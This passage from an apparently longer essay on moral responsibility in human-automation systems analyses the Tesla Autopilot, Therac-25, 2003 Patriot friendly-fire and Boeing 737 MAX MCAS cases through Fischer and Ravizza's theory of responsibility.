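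Feeling safe can be just as misleading. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta. In 7 of the 26 instances where users felt safe about the car's braking, the car hadn't braked as they wanted. Some of those users felt safe because they were ready to take over, which is reasonable, but McGee was confident because he expected the car to avoid the collision for him.

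### When everyone has an excuse

Some operators are at fault, and always blaming the system would be as unfair as always blaming the operator. If McGee's mechanism included Autopilot, he could say that the mechanism responded badly to parked cars and that he therefore lacked control. Tesla could answer that its engineers weren't driving, and each would then be blaming a part of the mechanism that belonged to someone else.

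Elish mentions a similar danger in the Therac-25 case. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the case to illustrate "the problem of many hands", in which so many programmers and executives contribute to a product that it becomes hard to see what any of them is responsible for. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on civilian harm caused by military teams of humans and AI, warns that an army may fail to assign responsibility because its operations are so complex, or may assign it unfairly to limit the political damage.

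Hospitals could face the same choice. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's recommendations and takes the blame when she misses a dangerous one. She has a good excuse if the chatbot hides the information she needs to check it, but not if it displays the patient's allergy next to the recommendation and she doesn't look. A wide boundary around the nurse, the chatbot and the hospital would make this difference harder to see.

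### Telling a fair finding from a crumple zone

An investigator should first establish what the operator's instruments showed at each moment, how long she had to act, and whether her controls would have worked. *Bad, mad, and cooked* observes that people in moral crumple zones may understand the situation but feel unable to affect it, or not understand it at all. Display logs can show what the operator could have known, and testing the controls can show whether she could have changed anything.

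The investigator also has to ask whether she caused her own ignorance.

| Accident | What the operators could find out | Why they didn't respond correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The water level, only through a misleading reading | They believed the reading |
| Therac-25 | Almost nothing, apart from patients' pain | The screen indicated that no dose had gone out |
| Air France 447 | That the plane was stalling, at first clearly and later not | Confusion, probably panic, and little practice |
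| Tempe | What was on the road, if the driver looked | She was looking at her phone |
| Key Largo | What was on the road, if McGee looked | He was looking for his phone and trusted Autopilot |

A simulator could provide stronger evidence. Suppose 20 trained crews face the readings from Three Mile Island without knowing about the accident, and 16 switch off the pumps, but only one does when an instrument shows the real water level. The display would then explain most of the mistakes, and it would be unfair to single out the crew who happened to be on duty. If only two of the 20 crews made the mistake with the original readings, the case against the real operators would be much stronger.

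Such a comparison can't settle everything, because a common mistake may still be culpable. If 16 of 20 drivers looked at their phones, that wouldn't excuse another driver who did the same, though it would give the manufacturer a strong reason to expect it. The investigator needs to know why people fail as well as how many do.

One could also try to measure the operator's influence. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses a human's causal responsibility for outcomes to estimate how meaningful their involvement is. A very low figure would suggest that an organisation had given someone responsibility without control. But an average over many cases can't settle how responsible the operator was in a particular one. A safety driver may make no difference on 999 trips but have a clear view, a working brake and enough time to stop on the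 thousandth.

The investigator should also ask the same questions about the people who designed the display, chose the operator's hours or approved the system for use. If they had accurate reports of the danger and months to act, while the operator had a false reading and a few minutes, a finding against her alone would be very hard to defend.

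## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people on board. The official inquiries mostly did not blame the soldiers at the controls. They found faults in the software, the training, the radio links and one of the aircraft. We can therefore draw narrow and wide boundaries around the same events and compare the results.

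A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and it reports to a battalion headquarters. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it as an Army psychologist. He explains that in semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where commanders would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there may be many friendly aircraft. When it entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, units used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage every step, and the Army came to rely on it.

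### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the shootdown. Late on 22 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for ballistic missiles. As the plane began to descend, the battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew's equipment sent a signal to check whether the object was friendly, and the crew fired after getting no reply.

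Several things could have shown them that the plane was friendly.

| Possible evidence | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|
| A reply to the encrypted identification signal | The Tornado's equipment had a fault |
| A reply to the unencrypted signal | The battery hadn't loaded the codes |
| The plane's flight path | The software's criteria for a missile were broad enough to fit it |
| A later change in the flight path | The soldiers fired first |
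| A wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US |

Ground crew checked the Tornado's identification equipment before take-off and found it working. The inquiry thought the equipment had most likely lost power without the cockpit instruments showing it. It also concluded that the battery's missing codes made the accident more likely, though a complete loss of power might have prevented the Tornado from identifying itself in either mode. The software's criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had no single cause.

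The battery had no communications equipment of its own and could reach battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry describes the battery as operating autonomously, meaning that it was largely cut off from other units, not that the machine acted alone.

It is less clear how far the machine acted alone. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide, which suggests somebody authorised the shot. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, describes Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic". Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. If the battery was in automatic mode, the crew may only have failed to stop the launch.

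The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, which had concentrated on generic threats, not on Iraqi weapons or false alarms. If the soldiers had waited, the plane's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a report that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft. The British inquiry found that the Tornado's crew had followed the published procedures for speed and height, and that the plane might have taken a different route if those procedures had accounted for the position of the Patriot batteries. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)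 reported that US investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew and that nobody was disciplined.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April, an F/A-18 was flying back to its aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings US Central Command released 20 months later. A Patriot battery mistook the plane for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also classified the plane's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front detected the plane, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The soldiers at all three places became more confident because they seemed to be confirming one another's observations. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

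Hawley gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the command centre told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only for them to prepare, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Near its target, the missile switched to its own seeker, which found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

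According to both accounts, the F/A-18 was lost for different reasons than the Tornado. An isolated battery shot down the Tornado after some of the plane's own equipment failed, whereas several connected units took part in the launch that destroyed the F/A-18.

Hawley's account explains more than Central Command's summary, which doesn't say why soldiers mistook a plane for a much faster missile. He also led an Army study whose staff read documents from the official inquiries. But he wrote the account 14 years after the event, and his earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), says only that the system misclassified the plane. The Defense Science Board warns that the data are often too sparse to establish the exact causes. Its full report and the board of inquiry reports that Hawley quotes are classified.

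### Only the person who fired

If headquarters had told the soldiers that a British plane was descending towards them, they would presumably have held their fire. On the narrow view, their judgement would therefore have responded to the fact that the Tornado was friendly, and they have an excuse because they didn't know it was. They don't seem to have caused their own ignorance. According to the inquiry, the poor link to headquarters might explain why the battery had trouble receiving the identification codes.

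Their training complicates this verdict. According to Hawley, a US Army board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills". A soldier using her own judgement might have wondered why a missile was following the path of a plane coming in to land. If she had learned to fire whenever the symbol appeared, that question might have played no part in the process that led her to fire. The process would then resemble the reflex of Horowitz and Scharre's operator, who pushes a button when a light goes on. The narrow mechanism belongs to the soldier in both cases, but it responds to far fewer reasons if it is only a drill.

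The person who fired on the F/A-18 is harder to identify. If the command centre ordered a launch, somebody there deliberately chose to fire, based on bad information. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. The tactical director decided only to get ready, and we have to ask whether he should have known what his order would do.

Patriot operators can stop a missile in flight. The Army's board of inquiry thought the tactical director had enough evidence to do so, and recommended a reprimand because he hadn't. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, but he doesn't say what the evidence was, so we can't tell whether the tactical director had time to notice and understand it. Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted. The Washington Post quotes the pilot's father, who had also flown in combat, as saying he didn't hold the soldiers responsible.

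### The crew and the software

If the software counts as part of the mechanism, the mechanism didn't respond to the fact that this Tornado was friendly. As long as the plane's equipment sent no signal and the soldiers trusted the screen, they would have fired at it as they would at a missile.

But the same crew and software would have spared a Tornado with working equipment. The British inquiry concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The mistake also fits an understandable pattern, which Fischer and Ravizza require for receptivity. The crew and software could fail to recognize a friendly plane when it didn't reply and its descent resembled a missile's. The crane's camera, by contrast, missed people haphazardly.

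The mechanism's error rate depends on what we count. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots shot down two, or one in 20,500. But US Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements. Nine were against ballistic missiles and the other two were the shootdowns, so the units were wrong in 18% of their engagements. Neither figure measures receptivity very well, because many of the 41,000 flights may never have come near a Patriot, and the totals leave out planes that the software misclassified but the soldiers spared.

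The two percentages are so far apart because friendly flights outnumbered the missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The Defense Science Board thought a largely automatic protocol and trust in the software would suit a heavy missile attack but suited this war poorly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriots had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up only about 0.2% of engagements, and soldiers would have had good reason to trust the screen. They had much less reason to trust it in the actual war, but their training hadn't prepared them to recognise the difference.

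It is also doubtful that the mechanism was the crew's own, because the soldiers had accepted the system without seeing the Army's evidence about its errors. Hawley reports that a series of tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified objects, but that this information was never included in operators' training. The soldiers were in the position of a dermatologist who has not been told her program's error rate.

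For the F/A-18, the answer depends on what the disputed track was. If the soldiers mistook the plane for a missile, better classification software could have corrected them. If the track was false from the start, they weren't assessing the plane at all. A signal identifying it as friendly might then have changed nothing, because they could have known a friendly plane was in the area and still believed there was a separate missile.

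### Adding the command network

In the Tornado's case, the larger mechanism includes headquarters, other batteries and the weak radio link between them. The inquiry thought that a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped the battery's crew recognise the plane as friendly. But we have to test the network as it was that night, when the battery was missing most of its communications equipment and received no warning. A well-connected battery might have responded to the fact that the Tornado was friendly, but that would be evidence about a different mechanism.

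Better connections did not prevent the shootdown of the F/A-18. To use reports from several radars, soldiers must work out whether the reports concern the same object, a task called track correlation. The Defense Science Board found that US air defences could not yet do this properly across different systems. According to Central Command, the units shared their reports, but this only reinforced the mistake.

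Suppose each battery reports a missile that isn't there on one night in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will make one on the same night only once in 10,000 nights, so agreement is strong evidence of a real missile. If the same radar interference affects both, they may both report a false missile once in 100 nights, and the second report adds almost nothing. The soldiers treated the reports as independent confirmation, but Central Command's summary doesn't establish whether they were. The mechanism that included all three units therefore seems no better at responding to the fact that the F/A-18 was friendly than one battery was.

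The network also had no obvious owner. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of air defence, while a land headquarters in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's Patriot batteries. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director comes closest to being the owner, since he gave the order. He could fairly answer for that order, but he had no similar relation to the batteries' radar reports.

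### Adding the designers and the Army

The people who wrote the classification criteria or designed the training could not have saved either plane in the last minute. They responded, or failed to respond, to the more general fact that Patriot could mistake friendly aircraft for missiles, which was a reason to tighten the criteria, warn the operators and train them on false alarms.

The Army had evidence of the problem long before 2003. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence, and he urged colleagues to be cautious with automatic mode, without success. The Army later reduced its crews' experience and training. The Defense Science Board adds that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve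 to fix it.

Hawley concludes that the shootdowns resulted from decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. His view that the crews did what they had learned to do is persuasive, but he had been warning the Army about automation since 1992, and the shootdowns seemed to prove him right. The British inquiry independently supports him on several points, including the criteria and the training. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of AEGIS, an air defence system for ships, and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. The Army could therefore have changed its policies without waiting for better machines.

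The Army could perhaps own a mechanism as a group agent. But the widest mechanism behind the Tornado's loss also includes a British plane, British maintenance and a route that the Army's air defenders didn't control. Even investigating all of it was difficult, and the *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee attributes part of the inquiry's delay to trouble getting US technical data in a compatible format. It seems better to say that the Army owned the process for training its crews and choosing its criteria, and that the Royal Air Force owned the process for checking its planes.

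### Correction after the deaths

The first correction, putting launchers on standby, took only days. According to Hawley, it then contributed to the loss of the F/A-18, because an order to get ready now caused the launchers to fire. After that, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in the war. The restriction protected friendly aircraft but didn't make the system better at telling them from enemies. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came, because they often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission and the batteries might have failed to stop one.

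The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports that the Army gave battalion command centres satellite radios and improved the software that identifies, classifies and correlates objects. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), in Armed Forces Journal, explains that the Army later added Weapon Safe, a feature that requires an operator's explicit consent before the system engages a target. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every plane's identification equipment be tested after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every type of failure. The Ministry of Defence wrote in 2004 that this work was under way.

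These changes show that both forces could respond to reasons, but not that either had responded to the right reason in time. The Tornado was friendly, which was a reason not to fire at it, and nothing the Army did a year later responded to that fact. The deaths gave the Army a new and very strong reason to fix a weakness it already had evidence of.

The Army therefore resembles Brown, who gives up his drug only when a reason is strong enough. Close calls, test results and a written warning hadn't changed its course, but three deaths and two official inquiries did. On Fischer and Ravizza's original condition, this reaction shows that the Army could also have acted on the earlier evidence, but on the stricter condition that Fischer considered in 2006, it might not show this. After the deaths, generals were paying attention and had asked researchers for help. The argument that the Army was therefore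 acting from a different mechanism seems no more convincing than it was for Brown, because investigating fatal accidents is a normal part of how armies make decisions.

The correction was also incomplete. By 2017 instructors were teaching operators to question the system's classifications and using incidents like those of 2003 in training. But Hawley reports that training hadn't become much longer, that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they were fully proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially during unscripted events. He isn't a neutral judge of the Army's progress, because he had recommended many of the reforms it left undone. Still, the Army had overlooked mistakes in tests before 2003, and it could no longer claim to be unaware of the system's weaknesses.

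## The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS

In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners to push their noses down repeatedly until they crashed, killing 346 people. Most 737 MAX pilots did not know that their plane had this system, whereas the soldiers operating the Patriot knew that software was classifying the objects on their screens, even if nobody had told them how often it was wrong.

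Much of the evidence about Boeing comes from the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The report is political and harsh, but it relies heavily on Boeing's own emails and interviews with senior managers.

### How MCAS worked

In 2011 Airbus was about to sell a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737, and Boeing thought it had no time to design a new plane, so it put larger engines on the existing one. They didn't fit in the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack. In a test manoeuvre that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires, pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled back, whereas the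 rules call for a smooth change. Boeing tried adding small vanes to the wings, and when they didn't solve the problem, it added MCAS.

MCAS used a sensor near the nose to measure the angle of attack. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Each plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS still pushed the nose down.

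Pilots could move the stabilizer back with electric switches on the control column. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS would activate again a few seconds after they stopped. To disable MCAS, they had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabilizer's motor. They then had to adjust the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

The original version of MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in fast, forceful manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely perform. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane also handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and allowed it to move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. After this change, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a part failed.

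Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

### The two flights

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to the plane that crashed the next day. On the plane's next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew how to respond. They flipped the cutout switches and landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the stabilizer or the switches.

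The next morning, a new crew flew the same plane out of Jakarta as Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. According to the Indonesian investigators, the captain kept moving the stabilizer back, then handed control to the first officer, who moved it back less each time. The plane dived into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had no known faults when it left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Soon after take-off, its left sensor began to give false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The pilots flipped the cutout switches, so a third command from MCAS had no effect. But the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn by hand. The pilots apparently restored electric power to get the nose up, and MCAS activated a fourth time. The plane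 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

### How quickly Boeing expected pilots to respond

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer, a familiar fault in which the motor keeps moving the stabilizer, and would deal with it within four seconds. This assumption matched FAA guidance. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from aviation authorities in several countries, looked for studies supporting that guidance and found none.

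The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded the same year that Boeing had not tested a realistic failure. A faulty sensor triggered MCAS, set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabilizer without any of these alarms, so they showed how pilots respond to one problem, not to several that seem unrelated. The crews of the two flights that crashed and the one that landed safely all responded differently, and none did what Boeing had assumed.

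Boeing also had a warning from its own staff. In a 2012 simulator test, one test pilot, with help from a colleague, dealt with a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked straight afterwards whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would not react in time. The test involved only two pilots in an unusual manoeuvre, so it can't show how often airline pilots would be that slow. Boeing recorded the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House committee found no sign that anyone gave it to the FAA.

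The assumed four-second response mattered because it affected how dangerous a failure seemed. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had assumed that pilots might take ten seconds, relying on one sensor would have been hard to defend. By assuming four, it rated the failure as less serious and did not require a second sensor. In its safety analysis, Boeing therefore drew a wide boundary, counting the pilots among the parts that made MCAS safe. But unlike the other parts, the pilots had to recognise a fault to deal with it, and Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed.

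### What Boeing told pilots and regulators

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have been expensive for airlines. In 2013 a group of employees discussed the risk that calling MCAS new would lead to more training and closer regulatory scrutiny. They decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but to describe it to others as an addition to the speed trim system, which already made small adjustments to the stabilizer. A Boeing employee whose job included representing the FAA's interests approved the plan.

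On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, Mark Forkner, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the House committee couldn't establish whether Forkner did.

Boeing answers that it told regulators about MCAS many times, by name, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version on test flights. Both claims may be true. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA's information about MCAS was scattered among groups that weren't in contact with one another. So the official who decided what pilots needed to read had not heard of the expanded version, even though other FAA staff had seen it in operation.

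Boeing's chief executive defended not telling pilots about MCAS, saying they need to know how to fly the plane, not how every system works. He was partly right, since the cutout switches stop a runaway stabilizer whatever its cause. But the Indonesian investigators pointed out that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would probably mistake it for the speed trim system, which moves the stabilizer more slowly. A warning that the two sensors disagreed might have helped the pilots, but it didn't work on most MAX aircraft, and Boeing kept delivering the planes despite knowing this.

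### Why the investigators disagreed

The Indonesian investigators blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019). *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) adds certification failures and pilot errors.

The Ethiopian investigators reached a much simpler conclusion in December 2022. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, they gave the probable cause as MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down because of false sensor data, and described its activation as "unrecoverable". Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022) reports that the head of the investigation criticised Boeing for not disclosing problems with MCAS early enough.

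The American board, the NTSB, had sent comments on a draft, but the Ethiopian investigators left them out of the final report. The NTSB (2022) therefore published them itself, and added further criticisms a month later (NTSB, 2023). It accepted that MCAS was part of the cause, but complained that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance, and argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures then in force. The French board, the BEA, made a similar complaint about the crew's performance. Flightradar24 says it is highly unusual for either board to publish separate comments.

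| Body | What its findings cover | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian investigators | Boeing, certification, the airline's maintenance, training and the pilots | Many causes contributed |
| Ethiopian investigators | The sensor and MCAS | MCAS made the plane unrecoverable |
| US and French boards | MCAS and the crew's performance | The crew's response needed more attention |
| House committee | Boeing's decisions and the FAA's oversight | Faulty assumptions, concealment and weak oversight |

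The conclusions depend partly on what each body examined. An investigation that covers only a sensor and software can't find that a pilot made a mistake. The House committee was considering new certification laws, so it had little reason to examine how Flight 302's pilots managed their speed.

The dispute over Flight 302 is also about whether the plane was recoverable, a question of fact that people who drew the same boundary could still answer differently. If it was unrecoverable, the pilots resemble Fischer and Ravizza's sailor with the broken rudder, because nothing they did could have changed the outcome. If it was recoverable, the outer path was still sensitive to their actions.

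The evidence suggests that both sides were partly right, because recovery got harder as the flight went on. The Lion Air crew that landed safely showed that pilots could survive a false activation, although they had a third person in the cockpit. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that nobody countered. Flight 302's crew probably could have saved the plane in the first minutes by slowing down and moving the stabilizer back before cutting power to its motor. By the time they were struggling with the wheel, they may have had no good options. John Lauber, a former member of the American board, argues in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that investigators should have examined why the crew didn't respond effectively. They could have done so without blaming the crew,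 since alarms, training and fear might explain the response.

National interests may also have influenced the dispute. Ethiopia's government owns Ethiopian Airlines, while Boeing and the regulator that approved the plane are American. The French board's comments are harder to explain this way, because Boeing's main rival, Airbus, has its headquarters in France. However, a French company also helps make the MAX's engines.

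The American board's later emphasis on the crew is compatible with its 2019 statement that Boeing expected too much of pilots. Designers should assume that some pilots will respond badly, and an investigator can still ask whether these pilots did.

### The court cases

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, but agreed to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions for three years. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Forkner stood trial for fraud the following year, and the jury acquitted him. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS and that prosecutors were making him a scapegoat.

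The acquittal doesn't contradict Boeing's admission, because the jury could convict Forkner only if it was sure beyond reasonable doubt that he had committed fraud, whereas Boeing made its admission to settle a case. The result is still awkward, because Boeing admitted to a deception carried out by two employees, and no court has convicted either of them.

In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the passengers who died were victims of Boeing's crime. He found that if Boeing had not deceived the FAA, pilots would have received adequate training and 346 people would not have died. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, he found that the outer path from the deception to the crashes was sensitive to what Boeing did. This path runs through the choices of regulators, airlines and pilots, and Fischer and Ravizza never worked out their test for cases of this kind.

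In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge O'Connor rejected the terms. The two sides then reached a new agreement without a guilty plea, and in November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the case at the department's request. He wrote that he did not think dismissal served the public interest but that he had no power to refuse it. Some of the victims' families asked a federal appeals court to overturn his decision.

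### Could the pilots own a mechanism that included MCAS?

A defender of the narrow view doesn't need to answer this question. The Lion Air captain saw the nose drop and kept correcting it, so his judgement was responding to reasons. MCAS lay on the outer path, between his hands and the movement of the plane. He is excused because he didn't know what was undoing his corrections, and nothing suggests that his ignorance was his fault.

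On the wide view, MCAS wasn't part of the Lion Air pilots' minds by Clark and Chalmers's conditions, because the pilots couldn't consult or trust a system they had never heard of. Under Hutchins's approach, MCAS was part of the system that controlled the plane's pitch, whether or not anyone in the cockpit knew about it.

Experiments would support Hutchins's view. Disconnecting the stabilizer's motor stops the nose from dropping, and a false sensor reading makes it drop. The pilots' corrections also interrupted MCAS, and its activations prompted more corrections. So both the pilots and MCAS were part of the mechanism that set the stabilizer's position. But two wrestlers also affect each other's movements, and one's muscles aren't part of how the other decides to move. We therefore can't infer that MCAS was part of how the pilots decided what to do.

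If we accept the wider mechanism anyway, the pilots' ignorance of MCAS would not by itself prevent them from owning that mechanism, since Fischer doesn't require people to know how their mechanisms work.

The requirement of appropriate evidence is a more serious obstacle. The captain of Flight 610 had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours, so he knew how the plane responded to him and could reasonably accept praise and blame for flying it. Boeing had designed the manuals and training so that pilots would treat the MAX as almost the same plane. His experience was still good evidence about a flight on which MCAS never activated, but it was misleading about one on which software could repeatedly move the stabilizer against his wishes. He had therefore taken responsibility for flying a 737 as he knew it, but not for a mechanism that included MCAS.

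An undisclosed function should prevent ownership only if it can change how the controls respond and the pilots had no good reason to expect it. A hidden program that saved a little fuel by adjusting the cabin temperature wouldn't prevent ownership, because it wouldn't affect the controls. A hidden crack in a bolt can also make a plane behave unexpectedly, but it doesn't seem to change what kind of mechanism the pilot acts from. One difference is that pilots know that parts break, and they accept responsibility for flying with that risk. The 737 MAX pilots had no comparable reason to expect an unannounced system that gave its own commands.

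The case of the Ethiopian pilots is less clear. A week after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings, and the FAA issued a directive the next day. Neither mentioned MCAS, but Boeing named and described it in a message on 10 November 2018, four months before Flight 302. The pilots' use of the cutout switches suggests they knew at least part of the recommended response. If they had also read about MCAS, they had reason to expect it.

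But a pilot can know that a system exists without having had a fair chance to learn how it behaves. The captain had flown the MAX for only 103 hours and reportedly had not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. If the airline had the information and didn't prepare him, it is partly responsible for what he didn't know. Even a pilot who had memorised Boeing's message might not have expected the wheel to be so hard to turn.

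### Knowledge divided among Boeing's staff

Boeing can't use the pilots' excuse, because its employees designed MCAS. But the knowledge that would have shown the danger was spread among many people.

| Person or group | What they knew or asked | What they lacked or did not do |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer, December 2015 | Asked whether one faulty sensor could affect MCAS | Boeing kept the single sensor |
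| An engineer, June 2016 | Asked what would happen with false sensor data | A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down |
| Staff who handled the internal documents | A test pilot had taken more than ten seconds | Apparently did not tell the FAA |
| Michael Teal, chief project engineer | Approved the redesign | Did not know about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the slow test pilot |

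Teal told the House committee that he knew none of the three facts when he approved the redesign. If that is true, his reasoning may have been sound but badly informed, though a chief engineer has a greater duty to ask questions than a pilot has to look for systems missing from his manual.

Could Boeing as a whole have been responsive to reasons that the person in charge was not aware of? List and Pettit's company had a fixed procedure for combining its managers' judgements. Boeing's employees knew the premises, but it isn't clear that Boeing had a reliable way to combine them. If each of the three facts had an independent 80% chance of reaching Teal, he would have learned all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

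Courts have sometimes added together what a company's employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a US appeals court accepted that a bank could know what its employees knew collectively, even if no single employee knew all of it. This rule is a sensible way to discourage companies from keeping their staff ignorant, but Fischer and Ravizza's receptivity requires seeing how reasons fit together. If one employee knows that a sensor can fail and another knows that pilots can be slow, it doesn't follow that anyone, or any organisation, recognises that a failed sensor could kill people.

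So divided knowledge doesn't form a responsive mechanism unless something in the company brings it together. That could be a person, a meeting or a rule that managers must see certain test results before they approve a design. To test Boeing's receptivity, we should keep its actual procedures fixed and ask whether they would have brought a serious danger to the attention of people who could change the design.

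The company did have such procedures, and on 22 June 2016 they partly worked. Engineers and test pilots met to discuss MCAS after a test flight on which it had repeatedly countered the pilot. They considered whether a false reading could trigger it and decided that a redesign was unnecessary. Boeing later told the FAA that its staff had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one. The people at that meeting had most of the relevant facts but misjudged the danger, which counts against the idea that Boeing failed only because nobody had an overall view of the problem.

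Boeing had built the safer version of MCAS for the tanker, so it could recognise the reasons for a second sensor and can less easily plead ignorance. It was also very responsive to concerns about the cost of training, which reached the people who wrote the manuals and changed what they wrote. The result showing a test pilot's slow response, however, stayed in internal documents for years. An imagined interviewer could easily understand this pattern, but would find that the company noticed reasons of cost more reliably than reasons of safety.

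The House committee reports that Boeing changed MCAS after the crashes to use both sensors. Like the Army's response after the Patriot shootdowns, this shows that the company could respond to a very strong reason, but not that it would have responded to a weaker one. A better test would be whether anyone mentioned the ten-second result at the June 2016 meeting. If somebody did and the others dismissed it, Boeing recognised the danger and chose badly. If nobody there knew about it, the next questions are who was supposed to bring it and whether that person had reason to think that MCAS's safety depended on it.
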